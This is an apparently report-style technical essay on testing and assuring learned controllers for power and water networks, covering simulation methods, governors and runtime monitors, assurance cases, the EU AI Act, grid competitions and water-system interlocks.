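Engineers can estimate rare risks with fewer simulation runs by using a method called splitting, which concentrates the runs on dangerous days. Suppose the water in a tank falls below 2 metres on one simulated day in 100, continues below 1.5 metres on one in 100 of those days, and reaches the fire reserve at 1 metre on one in 100 of the remainder. The reserve is then at risk on one day in a million, and ordinary simulation would need about 3 million runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing this at least once. With splitting, the computer saves the state of each run that reaches 2 metres and starts new runs from those states with new random demand. It does the same at 1.5 metres. With 1,000 runs at each stage, about ten reach the next level, and multiplying the three fractions gives an estimate from 3,000 runs. That estimate could easily be wrong by half. It would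 also miss a burst main that empties the tank from full, unless such bursts were common enough to appear in the first 1,000 runs.

A more aggressive search ignores how likely each scenario is. An algorithm adjusts the demand, the faults and their timing to make the margin of an STL formula as small as possible, much as Damare and colleagues searched for small input changes that made their neural network send unsafe commands. Engineers can reproduce any failure it finds and correct the cause. If it finds none, they still can't quantify the risk, because the search did not sample days in proportion to how often they occur.

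### Joining the simulators

Co-simulation runs simulators of different networks together so that each affects the others. It can show a failure spreading from the power network to the water supply, which would not appear in a simulator of either one alone. At agreed times, the water simulator sends the power simulator the load of each pump, and the power simulator sends back the voltage at each pumping station. If a station has lost power, the water simulator stops its pumps and calculates the water pressure without them.

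Linked simulators can miss a failure that starts and ends between two exchanges of values. The six voltage dips that made data centres in Virginia disconnect each lasted at most 66 milliseconds, so two simulators that exchanged values once a minute would almost certainly miss them all.

The interval can also create a failure that isn't real. Take the invented pair of inverters with a slope of 2, and let each approach the value on its curve gradually, with a time constant of 5 seconds. In continuous time this pair always settles. Now put the inverters in one simulator and the street's line in another, and let them exchange values every $\Delta$ seconds. Each inverter works with an old voltage until the next exchange, and from one exchange to the next their common swing is multiplied by

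$$e^{-\Delta/5} - 1.4\,\big(1 - e^{-\Delta/5}\big).$$

With an exchange every second, the factor is 0.56 and the swing dies away. With an exchange every 10 seconds, the factor is −1.08, so the simulated street oscillates more and more, although the real one would be steady. Engineers should halve the interval and check that the result stays the same before they trust a co-simulation.

A simulation can be large without testing several networks. Ma and colleagues' simulation of New York, with about 10,000 sensor nodes, is evidence that one monitor can oversee many streets. But the reported gains are in waiting times and noise, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a power cut would also leave those streets without water.

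### Real equipment, then real authority

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real controller runs as it would in service, but a simulator calculates the network's response and sends the controller the measurements. Such tests can expose physical faults that a simulated controller wouldn't have, such as a loose wire. They can also expose delays and misunderstandings about units or signs, such as manufacturers' conflicting conventions for reactive power.

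CISA and its partner agencies recommend that operators begin with low-fidelity tests, which are quick to repeat, and then move to more realistic equipment outside the live system, including hardware in the loop. They say the AI should enter production only after enough of this testing, but do not specify how much. They describe the move into production as additional testing too.

A team at Sandia National Laboratories has taken AI-driven voltage control through a similar sequence, from computer simulation to laboratory tests with real grid hardware, then to demonstrations at two sites in Lubbock, Texas (Shein, 2026, *Sandia Labs working to boost a resilient grid with AI*). Demonstrations at two sites can reveal faults in wiring or timing, but not interactions that need dozens of controllers. NLR, a US energy laboratory, has a platform that connects simulated and emulated energy systems to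 real devices, and a separate isolated environment in which specialists can attack AI models (NLR, *Security of Artificial Intelligence*).

Before a learned controller gets any authority, it can run in shadow mode. It receives live measurements and computes commands, but the utility only records them and the old controller keeps running the pumps. This shows, without risk, how often the governor would have intervened. However, the new controller's commands never affect the measurements it later receives. If it would have let a tank run down during the afternoon, the record doesn't show what it would have done that evening with a half-empty tank, because the old controller kept the tank full. A shadow test of fifty controllers also doesn't show whether they would disturb one another, because none of their commands are carried out.

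Interactions appear only when the controllers have authority, so a utility should grant it to a few at a time. At each stage, engineers should make a small deliberate disturbance and measure how much of it is left a round later, because the absence of failures doesn't show that the next stage is safe. On the street with a slope of 1, the first two inverters would pass and the trouble would start with the third. Engineers who measure 0.4 with one inverter and 0.7 with two can predict 1.0 with three and stop before installing the third. Each stage also has to last long enough to include difficult conditions, since releasing pump controllers only in summer doesn't test them with frozen pipes.

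### TAIGR and the Idaho test grid

Utilities can't easily create a short circuit on a live city network to see what a learned controller does, but Idaho National Laboratory (INL) can run that test on its own network. INL's *Critical Infrastructure Test Range Complex (CITRC)* (2026) describes a utility-scale test bed on an 890-square-mile desert site, with line crews who can rearrange the network and start faults on live equipment.

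The laboratory has launched a programme called Testing for AI Grid Resilience (TAIGR) to look for risks in grid-management systems that use AI. *TAIGR* (Huffman, 2025) reports that the programme began with a two-day workshop for utilities, vendors, federal regulators and universities. Vendors were keen to sell AI tools, but many admitted that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks. INL and industry partners then began AMARANTH, a project funded by the US Department of Energy to study the safety and resilience of such tools. The test grid, which operates at up to 138 kilovolts, will support the tests.

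INL's concerns include models that give operators plausible but wrong recommendations, and attackers who manipulate a model's data. TAIGR is voluntary, and its working groups had not yet developed the test procedures when Huffman wrote in August 2025. He describes plans but reports no test results. A full-scale grid would be the right place to find out how several learned controllers and their governors behave during a real fault, but the announced plans don't commit INL to testing them together.

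### The assurance case

An assurance case is a document that connects these pieces of evidence, none of which is enough by itself. It starts with a claim, such as "this tank will not overflow", and divides it into smaller claims until each is supported by a calculation, a test or a record. A good case also states the conditions under which the evidence holds. For the invented tank, these conditions include the gauge's accuracy, the time between readings, the pump's stopping time, and demand of at least 0.05 cubic metres a second.

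These conditions become operating limits. The utility should have a monitor check them during operation where possible. For example, when a flow meter shows demand below 0.05, the governor uses a lower switching limit at once, before anyone revises the document. The utility can inspect other conditions only from time to time, such as how long the pump takes to stop after ten years of wear.

Retraining a neural network doesn't affect the proof that its governor enforces a local limit, but evidence about the whole network may depend on how the learned controllers normally behave. Suppose a new version saves money by keeping tanks closer to their upper limits. Every governor still enforces its limit, but when demand drops suddenly, 50 governors may stop their pumps in the same minute, where only five did before, and the electrical feeders lose all that load at once.

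| Change | Evidence that still holds | Evidence to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained neural network, same governor | The local switching limit | How often governors intervene, and how many at once |
| Slower or less accurate gauge | Tests of how the pump stops | The switching limit |
| Replacement pump or fallback | Calibration of the gauge | Recoverable states and the switching limit |
| New learned controller nearby | Tests of the station's own equipment | Stability of the shared network and any contracts |

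After each update, engineers should reopen every claim in the assurance case that relied on something the update changed. This is practical only if they recorded which assumptions each claim depends on when they wrote the case. CISA and its partners advise operators to keep refining AI models with new operating data and to validate them in simulation before deployment. Utilities that follow this advice will reopen the case routinely. Small utilities with a single technical employee might do better to update once a year.

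### What the EU's AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its main duties for city networks don't apply yet. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in the management of road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the starting date for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists delays in technical standards and national arrangements among the reasons. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, high-risk systems for use by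 public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any event. This deadline may matter to city-run utilities.

Once the duties apply, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, assess whether it conforms to the rules, and register it before it goes into service. The organisation that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that an organisation that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system can become its provider. A utility that plans to retrain a vendor's controller on its own data should therefore first check whether this counts as a substantial modification. In May 2026, three of the European standards meant to show providers how to comply were open for public comment, and most of the others were still in preparation.

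Under the amended law, a system counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, exclude systems intended solely for functions such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the test for infrastructure a "narrow gateway".

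A neural network that schedules pumps to save electricity may well fall outside the Act's high-risk rules because its purpose is purely economic, even though it sends the commands that could empty a tank. The rules would cover an AI-based monitor that watches for low pressure. If the monitor and governor are conventional software, the design may contain no high-risk AI at all. Engineers might welcome this, since it rewards them for keeping the safety function simple. But the Act would then not require anyone to show that the governor works, and any such requirement would have to come from other law.

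The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives draft examples.

| Network | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Analysing traffic flow without directly changing signals |
| Water | Sensing water pressure; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example given |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand |

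Some of the examples in the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* are hard to reconcile. A system that detects anomalies in grid data to support operators' decisions is classed as high-risk, but one that detects them for a human operator to check is not. The human check only weakly justifies the difference, because human involvement does not affect classification, according to Mondaq's summary of the same draft guidelines. The examples also accompany drafts from May 2026, before the July amendment narrowed the definition, so the maker of a traffic-light optimiser could now argue that the product is only meant to improve traffic flow. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such an argument authoritatively.

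*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* takes AI in machinery, which may include some pumps, out of the full high-risk regime. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules.

### Functional-safety standards and CISA's guidance

Functional-safety standards cover conventional monitors and interlocks. The general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and related standards cover process plants and railways. IEC 61508 is voluntary, but laws, contracts and regulators can make it compulsory. It has four levels of reliability. For a function that operates continuously, the third level allows less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. By the rule of $3/n$, a utility would need about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure to demonstrate this by operation alone, which would take 50 independent stations about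 68 years. Designers therefore rely on analysis and a controlled development process, which is much easier for a few hundred lines of pump logic than for a neural network.

The standard separates the safety function from the ordinary control system, much as runtime assurance separates the governor from the learned controller. A designer who hasn't built the ordinary control system to the safety standard may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours. The same limit is sensible for a learned controller. With 50 stations, it means planning for a dangerous command at one of them about every 12 weeks.

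CISA and its partners note that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and that current international AI standards mostly concern office computing. In their voluntary guidance for industrial equipment, they advise operators to set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI, to limit AI's active control unless a person is in the loop, and to add the new ways the AI could fail to existing safety procedures. They also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. The thresholds amount to a switching condition, but the guidance does not specify how to calculate them or require proof that the state is still recoverable.

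Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which brought security problems they still struggle with. They think the remedies will be much cheaper now than once utilities depend on AI.

### Who answers for interactions

Suppose a water utility's pump scheduler and a bus company's charging controller both respond to cheap electricity at midnight and overload the feeder they share. Each has a governor, an assurance case and a clean test record. Neither operator has tested with the other's software, and neither has the right to demand it.

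The EU's draft guidelines cover a similar case, but not this one. According to Mondaq, the guidelines treat several AI systems as one if the systems form a larger system with a combined purpose, or coordinate linked actions that serve a high-risk purpose. That should stop a vendor from splitting one risky product into several that look harmless. But the scheduler and the charging controller have no common purpose and don't coordinate. They only react to the same price. The Service Desk does not class a similar example, an AI system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes, as high-risk. The system's errors could mislead market players and affect grid stability, but the Service Desk considers the link to any harm indirect.

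CISA and its partners ask each operator to define the responsibilities of its own staff, vendors and integrators. An assurance case under IEC 61508 begins by defining a boundary around the equipment. Neither approach assigns anyone to test how systems with different owners interact. In electricity, the network operator is the natural choice to do this testing, and NERC has advised utilities to agree with large customers on how quickly those customers may reconnect. No organisation has an equally clear view of power, water and roads together.

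A connection agreement could close part of the gap. Before the charging site joins the feeder, the network operator could ask the bus company how much the site's load can change in a minute, what its fallback does, what triggers the fallback, and how long the site waits before reconnecting. The bus company could answer without revealing its neural network or its timetable. Those answers would be enough for the operator to include the site in a co-simulation, and the operator could require notice whenever an update changes one of them.

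## Electric power networks

A network operator who has collected such answers from every large customer still needs protection in case one answer is wrong. Power networks have had automatic safeguards for about a century, and these already perform some of the functions of runtime assurance.

The most common automatic safeguard in power networks is the protective relay, which measures current and voltage at one point and opens a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a fault. Under-frequency load shedding disconnects blocks of customers when the frequency falls too far, starting at 49 hertz in continental Europe. On local distribution lines, automatic fault isolation and restoration opens the switches on either side of a damaged section, then supplies the healthy sections from a neighbouring line. A remedial action scheme performs a preset action after a specified event. For example, if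 two of the three lines leaving a power station trip together, the scheme may immediately shut down a generator so that the third line does not overload.

| Safeguard | What it measures | Typical speed | How much of the network it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | Current and voltage at its own terminals | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds for a short circuit, up to minutes for an overload | One line or transformer |
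| Under-frequency load shedding | Frequency at a substation | Hundreds of milliseconds | The balance of the whole grid, but not where the problem is |
| Fault isolation and restoration | Fault indicators, switch positions, load on nearby lines | Seconds to minutes | One distribution line and its neighbours |
| Remedial action scheme | The state of listed lines and generators | Usually under a second | The listed equipment, which may be far apart |

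Each safeguard combines a monitor, a switching condition and a governor with one fixed action. The safeguards don't receive the learned controller's commands, so a relay responds to an overload the same way whether a neural network or a heatwave caused it.

### What protection leaves unchecked

Suppose three identical lines, each rated at 100 MW, carry 240 MW into a city. Each carries 80 MW, and every relay reads a normal value. If a tree brings down one line, the other two carry 120 MW each. Unless someone reduces the flow within minutes, a relay disconnects one of them to prevent overheating, and the last line then has to carry all 240 MW. Its relay disconnects it too, and the city loses power even though every relay worked as designed.

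Operators guard against this with the N−1 rule, which requires the network to survive the loss of any single line, transformer or generator without overloading the rest. Here the rule limits the total to 200 MW. This limit comes much closer to testing whether the network is in a recoverable state than the relays' limit of 100 MW a line does. A learned controller could run the lines at a total of 230 MW all year without tripping a relay, provided no line failed. That record would be little evidence that its commands were safe.

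The other safeguards depend on studies of the network operating as its designers expected. A learned controller that changes which lines are connected may leave a remedial action scheme responding to a configuration those studies did not cover. Load shedding, which could not stop the Iberian blackout, works only if the blocks it disconnects are consuming power. On a sunny afternoon, a district with many solar panels may be supplying power instead, and disconnecting it would make the shortage worse.

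Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, propose a safety filter that acts before the frequency reaches its limit. The ideal version changes the inverters' commands just enough to keep the frequency within bounds, but it needs a central computer and a model of the whole grid. The practical version runs at each inverter and uses only local estimates of the frequency and how fast it is changing. Because this version only approximates the ideal one, they calculate how much the two could differ and how far the frequency might then exceed its limits. They tested it in a detailed simulation of a 39-node grid.

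### Relieving a line by changing the connections

Operators can often relieve an overloaded line without changing any generator's output. Suppose two 60 MW generators at substation A supply a town at B over two routes. The short route has a third of the long route's reactance, so it carries three-quarters of the power, or 90 MW, although its limit is 80 MW. The long route carries 30 MW and could carry 70 MW. If the operator disconnects the two halves of substation A from each other, leaving one generator and one route on each, each route carries 60 MW and the overload disappears. However, losing either route then cuts off a generator.

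A real network offers an enormous number of such choices, which is why researchers apply machine learning to network reconfiguration. The French transmission operator RTE and its partners set up a series of competitions on the problem, called Learning to Run a Power Network. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition, which offered more than 70,000 switching actions as well as changes to generation. Each entry had to run a simulated grid for 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps. A line that stayed overloaded too long disconnected automatically, and the week ended as soon as any customer lost supply. In one of the two tracks, an opponent also disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. Doing nothing scored 0, completing a week scored 80, and the last 20 points were for cutting costs.

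A team from Baidu won both tracks with a neural network, scoring 59.26 on the track with an opponent and 51.06 on the track that varied the share of renewable energy. Learning made more difference on the opponent track. An entry with no learned part, which simulated 200 chosen actions in a fixed order, came second on the renewable track with 49.32, but a similar entry scored only 41.38 against the opponent.

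The top ten entries on each track all simulated actions before choosing one. In those that used reinforcement learning, the neural network proposed a few actions and the simulator compared them. These entries also followed fixed rules, such as acting only when a line was near its limit and reconnecting lines when allowed. Waiting until a line is near its limit avoids unnecessary switching and limits how often the network can make a mistake. Even so, seven weeks went unfinished on one track, and nine of 24 went unfinished on the track with the opponent, nearly all of those nine in winter, when demand was high.

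*Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) traces how the leading entries since 2019 have moved from neural networks that chose actions directly towards tree search, which explores simulated sequences of actions. Its own experiments use a grid of 14 substations. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark designed with transmission operators, includes limits on lines and generators as task constraints, along with a requirement not to split the grid into islands.

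### A controller that simulates before it acts

The competitions continue under AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project. One of its earlier studies, *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), divided the switching decisions among several learning agents under a central coordinator. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller built for the 2026 challenge with no learned decision rule. The simulated grid has 118 nodes, 186 lines and 62 generators.

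While every line is below 90 per cent of its limit, the controller mostly does housekeeping, such as returning generators to their cheapest settings. Above that level it may adjust generation and storage. It searches for switching actions as well when it predicts that some line will reach 130 per cent of its limit if nothing changes. It simulates each candidate over the next ten minutes and scores the resulting states, mainly by

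$$\Psi = -\sum_\ell [1-\rho_\ell]_+^2 + 200\sum_\ell (1+\kappa_\ell)\,[\rho_\ell-1]_+^2,$$

where $\rho_\ell$ is the load on line $\ell$ as a share of its limit, $\kappa_\ell$ is the number of consecutive steps it has been overloaded (counted up to three), and $[\;]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. Lower is better. A line at half its limit subtracts 0.25. A line at 110 per cent adds 4 in its first overloaded step and 8 in its third.

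The rising penalty matters because the simulated protection disconnects a line only in its fourth consecutive overloaded step, unless the load exceeds twice the limit. A ten-minute simulation covers two steps, so it ends before a new overload could disconnect a line this way. When a line is already overloaded, the controller also checks whether its chosen action would keep the grid running for 40 minutes, and looks for a better one if not.

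In the final test the controller completed 189 of 208 weeks. Krame Kadurha and colleagues also ran it on 764 other weeks with parts removed, and compared it with simpler controllers.

| Controller | Weeks completed, out of 764 |
|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 |
| Without the 40-minute check | 688 |
| Without the existing optimiser | 631 |
| Doing nothing | 152 |
| Only reconnecting lines | 92 |
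| The existing optimiser alone | 70 |

The optimiser in the table is a published program that adjusts generation and storage using a linear approximation of the grid. Used alone, it did worse than doing nothing, mostly because it led to changes that the generators could not make. In the full controller, its proposals had to pass a simulation before they were used. When Krame Kadurha and colleagues removed parts of that controller one at a time, removing the optimiser hurt performance most. This supports the basic idea of runtime assurance, that an unreliable component can be useful if its outputs are checked first, although other parts of the controller also helped.

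Some of the controller's success came from a quirk of the benchmark, whose simulated attacker abandons an attack on a region if one of the lines it could target there is already disconnected. The controller therefore keeps one of these lines disconnected in each of the three regions when loads permit. This cut successful attacks from 2,378 to 62 over the 764 weeks and raised the number of weeks the controller completed from 679 to 706. The tactic would not prevent storm damage, and the disconnected line would leave the region with less spare capacity. The controller disconnects these lines based on load alone, without simulating the result.

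Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried learned components in earlier versions. A component that proposed extra actions brought no detectable gain, one that ranked actions only matched the hand-written formula, and one that chose actions directly got worse with training. They caution that these results apply to the models they tested, not to learning in general.

The 19 failures amount to 9 per cent of the test weeks, a rate no operator could accept, though the benchmark attacks lines far more often than a real grid loses them. A more serious limitation for runtime assurance is that the simulations of candidate actions leave out sudden line failures, so an action can pass even if the next failure would start a cascade. To work as a governor, the check would need to repeat the simulation for each plausible failure, as the N−1 rule does. There seems to be time for many of these simulations, since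 99 per cent of decisions took less than 0.77 seconds and each step lasts five minutes.

### Voltage control with a learned safety layer

Learned voltage controllers work on smaller networks and act more often. Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026), in *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*, simulated a standard 123-node distribution line, or feeder, with a load of about 3.5 MW. Three electronic links could move power between parts of the feeder and between its three phases. Every three minutes, a learned controller at each link set how much power to move, aiming to balance the phases while keeping the voltage within 3 per cent of nominal.

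The safety layer resembles Simplex. A classifier $C$ gives the combined command $a^b$ of all three links a score, and the command that reaches the links is

$$a = \begin{cases} a^b & \text{if } C(s,a^b) > 0,\\ a^r & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the state of the feeder and $a^r$ a replacement from a second set of controllers. Judging the three commands together catches combinations that are unsafe even though each command would be harmless alone. But the classifier and the replacement controllers are neural networks too, so the design has no trusted fallback, and the classifier does not test the replacement before it goes out. A separate calculation, based on the physics of the links, keeps their commands within the capacity of the equipment. That part doesn't depend on learning.

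Hussain and colleagues support the design with a probabilistic bound. In training, the classifier incurs a loss of $\max(0, 1 - yC)$ for each action, where $y$ is 1 if the action turned out safe and −1 if it did not. An unsafe action with a score of zero or more therefore costs at least 1, so the share of such actions cannot exceed the average loss. The bound covers all unsafe actions only if every replacement also scores zero or more, which they assume. It also concerns the average loss in future operation, which past data can only estimate. (A further bound, on unsafe actions that receive high scores, is wrong as printed. The argument limits how often an action is both unsafe and highly scored. If unsafe actions are rare, most of them could still score highly.)

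The controllers were tested on eight simulated days that they had not trained on. The voltage went outside its limits in about two of the 3,840 steps (0.05 per cent), by at most 0.4 per cent of nominal. Hussain and colleagues do not say whether the safety layer was on during this test. They describe it as optional after training, and report that a decision takes 11 milliseconds with it and 6 without.

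The conventional method used for comparison was AC optimal power flow, which calculates the best commands from a full model of the feeder. It scored 0.989 out of 1 for balance and voltage, against 0.957 for the learned controllers and at most 0.935 for other learning methods. It was also given the day's demand and sunshine in advance. It took 11 to 25 minutes to compute all 480 steps of a day, or 1.4 to 3.1 seconds a step. Hussain and colleagues stress the total time, but the method's tendency to stall without finding an answer is a stronger reason to want an alternative.

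At most utilities, a learned controller would replace something simpler, such as inverters that follow fixed curves. Two other simulations compared learned controllers with this kind of local control, called droop control. *PowerZooJax* (2026) counted the steps per run in which voltage broke a tightened limit. *Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation* (2026), which used the batteries of parked cars, counted the hours in which the average voltage was too low.

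| Test | No control | Droop control | Learned control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PowerZooJax*, tightened limits | 8.73 steps | 5.97 steps | 4.91 steps |
| Parked cars, mild load | 13 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Parked cars, mild load, with limits on the vehicles | 13 hours | 11 hours | 12 hours |
| Parked cars, heavy load | 17 hours | 17 hours | 17 hours |

The advantage over droop control is modest at best. Under heavy load, no method removed any hours of low voltage, probably because the cars could not supply enough power. In *PowerZooJax*, a version trained with an explicit penalty for violations (7.94 steps) did worse than the ordinary learned controller. Adding a safety term to the training apparently does not replace checking commands in operation.

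Akter and Nazaripouya (2026), in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, check a learned controller's commands during training. Their program simulates each command on a 13-node feeder before applying it. If a voltage would deviate from nominal by more than 5 per cent, the program tries switching a capacitor, then adjusts a battery's reactive power and finally its active power. They call this human guidance, but formulas determine the corrections. After training, the controller ran without corrections for 50 simulated days and had no violations, while the other learned controllers broke limits at 0.36 to 2.82 per cent of measured points.

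By the rule for clean records, violations could still occur on about 6 per cent of days even after 50 independent days without one. The largest deviation was 4.89 per cent, just inside the limit. A utility would have good reason to keep the correction program running after training, because it is the part that most resembles a governor.

### The distance to city scale

A city with a peak demand of 1,000 MW has the load of nearly 290 feeders like the one Hussain and colleagues simulated. Each feeder could have its own controller, but feeders share substations, and the study did not test how the controllers would affect one another there. Designs with a more conventional fallback have run on even smaller networks, with BC-Simplex governing one inverter and Distributed Simplex governing four in its test.

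The 118-node competition grid represents a transmission network, in which a whole city may appear as a few nodes. It leaves out the street-level networks and inverters below those nodes, and its five-minute steps are too long to capture events as fast as the voltage dips in Virginia. The competition results therefore suggest that a computer can search a large network quickly enough to be useful, but how real relays and inverters would respond to its actions remains untested.

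### Advice and direct control

Grid operators so far mostly want advice from AI. *AI for the Grid*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70 per cent of grid operators used AI to manage and plan equipment, but only 23 per cent used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. Operators were sceptical of relying on it for critical decisions. CSIS describes AI tools for the US grid as still at the pilot stage. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, says that machine learning can assist operators with real-time insights and recommendations, but this is not evidence that such a system is running. Sandia's field demonstrations of voltage control in Lubbock come closer to direct control.

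Advice is practical only when the system needs decisions rarely enough for an operator to review them. In the 2020 competition, Baidu's entry reconfigured substations 299 times in 24 test runs, about a dozen times per run. An operator could review each proposal alongside its simulated result, and Marot and colleagues envisage such assistants instead of full autonomy. The voltage controllers of Hussain and colleagues issue 480 sets of commands a day. Nobody could review them all carefully, so human approval would provide little protection, and an automatic governor would have to check them instead.

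Language models can influence a grid without directly controlling its switches. In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), a language model improves the examples from which a smaller, separate controller learns to switch lines. In simulation, the trained controller reduced the rate of voltage violations from 1.5–4.3 per cent to below 0.5 per cent. The smaller controller still issues the switching commands, and engineers can place it behind a governor.

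In November 2024 NERC, the North American standards body, published a non-binding white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time control room operations. Under NERC's enforceable reliability standards, the operator is responsible for keeping the grid within its limits, whatever software recommended an action. The large-load standards that the federal regulator ordered in July 2026 concern data centres as customers, so they will not establish how a utility should test a learned controller.

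The existing standard for remedial action schemes may be a better model. It requires an outside review before a new or functionally changed scheme goes into service, and another evaluation at least every five years. That schedule suits a fixed rule that trips a generator when two lines fail. A neural network that its owner retrains every month would need a new review each time, unless the reviewers examined a fixed governor that limits the neural network's commands.

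## Water supply and wastewater

Unlike a power grid, which must match supply to demand second by second, a water network can run on its tanks for hours. A governor that stops a pump, or even a whole treatment works, therefore rarely cuts off customers straight away.

Pressure changes leave little time to respond. When a valve closes or a pump stops, the change in pressure travels along the pipe at about 1,200 metres a second, covering 10 kilometres in about eight seconds. *Improving Stability of Electronically Controlled Pressure Reducing Valves Through Gain Compensation* (Janus and Ulanicki, 2018) uses this speed to model a main in a large British city. If water flowing at 1 metre a second stops suddenly, the pressure rises by about 120 metres of head, enough to burst a weak main. Valves on large mains therefore move slowly. The valve in the model needs at least 87 seconds to close fully,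 and a governor must not override that limit, even in an emergency.

Contamination spreads slowly, and a utility may notice it late. Water moving at 0.3 metres a second covers about a kilometre an hour, so a dosing fault at midnight reaches a tap 8 kilometres away at around 8 a.m. Standard laboratory tests for bacteria take about a day. Closing the outlet of the treatment works holds back only the water that has not yet left. A fallback controller cannot bring back the rest, so the utility has to flush the pipes and warn customers.

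Stopping the pump is the safe fallback for a drinking-water tank because it prevents overflow, but at a sewage pumping station it lets the well fill until sewage spills. The fallback there is to run the pumps, which can cause harm if many stations do so at once in a storm. For example, if ten stations each pump 50 litres a second towards a treatment works that can take only 300, sewage spills at the works instead.

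### Safety conditions and interlocks

The main conditions concern level, pressure, flow and quality. The interlocks below are typical, though the details vary between sites.

| Quantity | Safety condition | Typical interlock | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Tank above its fire reserve and below its rim; sewage well below its overflow | A float switch stops the filling pump; another starts a standby sewage pump | The further rise while a pump slows down |
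| Pressure | High enough at every tap, and within the pipes' rating | A pressure switch stops the pump; a relief valve opens | A surge somewhere else in the network |
| Flow | Pumps never run dry; sewage moves fast enough to carry solids | A pump stops if no water passes through it; a check valve blocks reverse flow | A partly blocked pipe |
| Quality | Chlorine, acidity and cloudiness within limits | Dosing pumps run only while water flows; a bad reading closes the outlet | Anything the sensors do not measure |

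Janus and Ulanicki give about 15 metres of head as an example of the minimum pressure at a tap. A controller that always raises the pressure to stay safely above the minimum also increases leakage and the risk of bursts.

An interlock works best with its own sensor. If the float switch is separate from the level gauge, a stuck gauge cannot disable both the learned controller's monitor and the last protection against overflow. The governor must still act before the interlock, as it did at the hypothetical tank's switching limit.

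### Mass balance

Water that enters a tank must either leave it or raise the level. This is a physical invariant, a relation that holds whatever the controller does. For a tank of area $A$, with level $h$ and measured inflow and outflow volumes $V_{in}$ and $V_{out}$ over an interval $T$, the check is

$$\big|A\,(h_{t+T} - h_t) - (V_{in} - V_{out})\big| \leq E,$$

where $E$ is the largest mismatch that measurement error can explain.

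The hypothetical tank used earlier has an area of 100 square metres, a gauge accurate to 0.02 metres and flow meters accurate to 2 per cent. In ten minutes the pump delivers 120 cubic metres and customers draw 30, so the level should rise by 0.90 metres. Two gauge readings can add an error of up to 0.04 metres, and the flow meters can add another 0.03. A measured rise below 0.83 or above 0.97 metres therefore means that an instrument is wrong or that water is going somewhere it should not. A stuck gauge would fail the same check after one minute.

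A slow error is harder to detect. If inflow and outflow are both 0.10 cubic metres a second, the meters' tolerance allows a discrepancy in level of 0.14 metres an hour, so a gauge that drifts more slowly than this always passes the check. After five hours, its reading could be wrong by about 0.7 metres. A failed check also doesn't show which instrument is faulty. Identifying it requires the kind of redundancy that Al-Eryani analysed. Mass balance can't detect contamination either, because contaminated water has the same volume as clean water.

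### The Singapore testbed

Much of the experimental work on such checks uses Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working purification plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It produces five gallons (19 litres) of drinking water a minute, according to *Towards Learning and Verifying Invariants of Cyber-Physical Systems by Code Mutation* (2016), and a tank level that is too high or too low can damage its machinery. *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection* (Feng, Palleti and colleagues, 2019) describes its six stages: raw-water storage, chemical dosing, ultrafiltration, removal of leftover chlorine under ultraviolet lamps, reverse osmosis, and storage of clean water. Six PLCs run the plant, using 24 sensors and 27 actuators.

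Its best-known data set covers 11 days of continuous running. The plant ran normally for seven days, and researchers then attacked it 36 times over the next four. *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017) describes attacks that stopped a valve from opening or reported a tank as emptier than it was. About 12 per cent of the 449,919 samples from those four days were recorded during an attack, according to *SRLR* (2025). These were deliberate attacks on conventional controllers, but a broken sensor can produce some of the same false readings.

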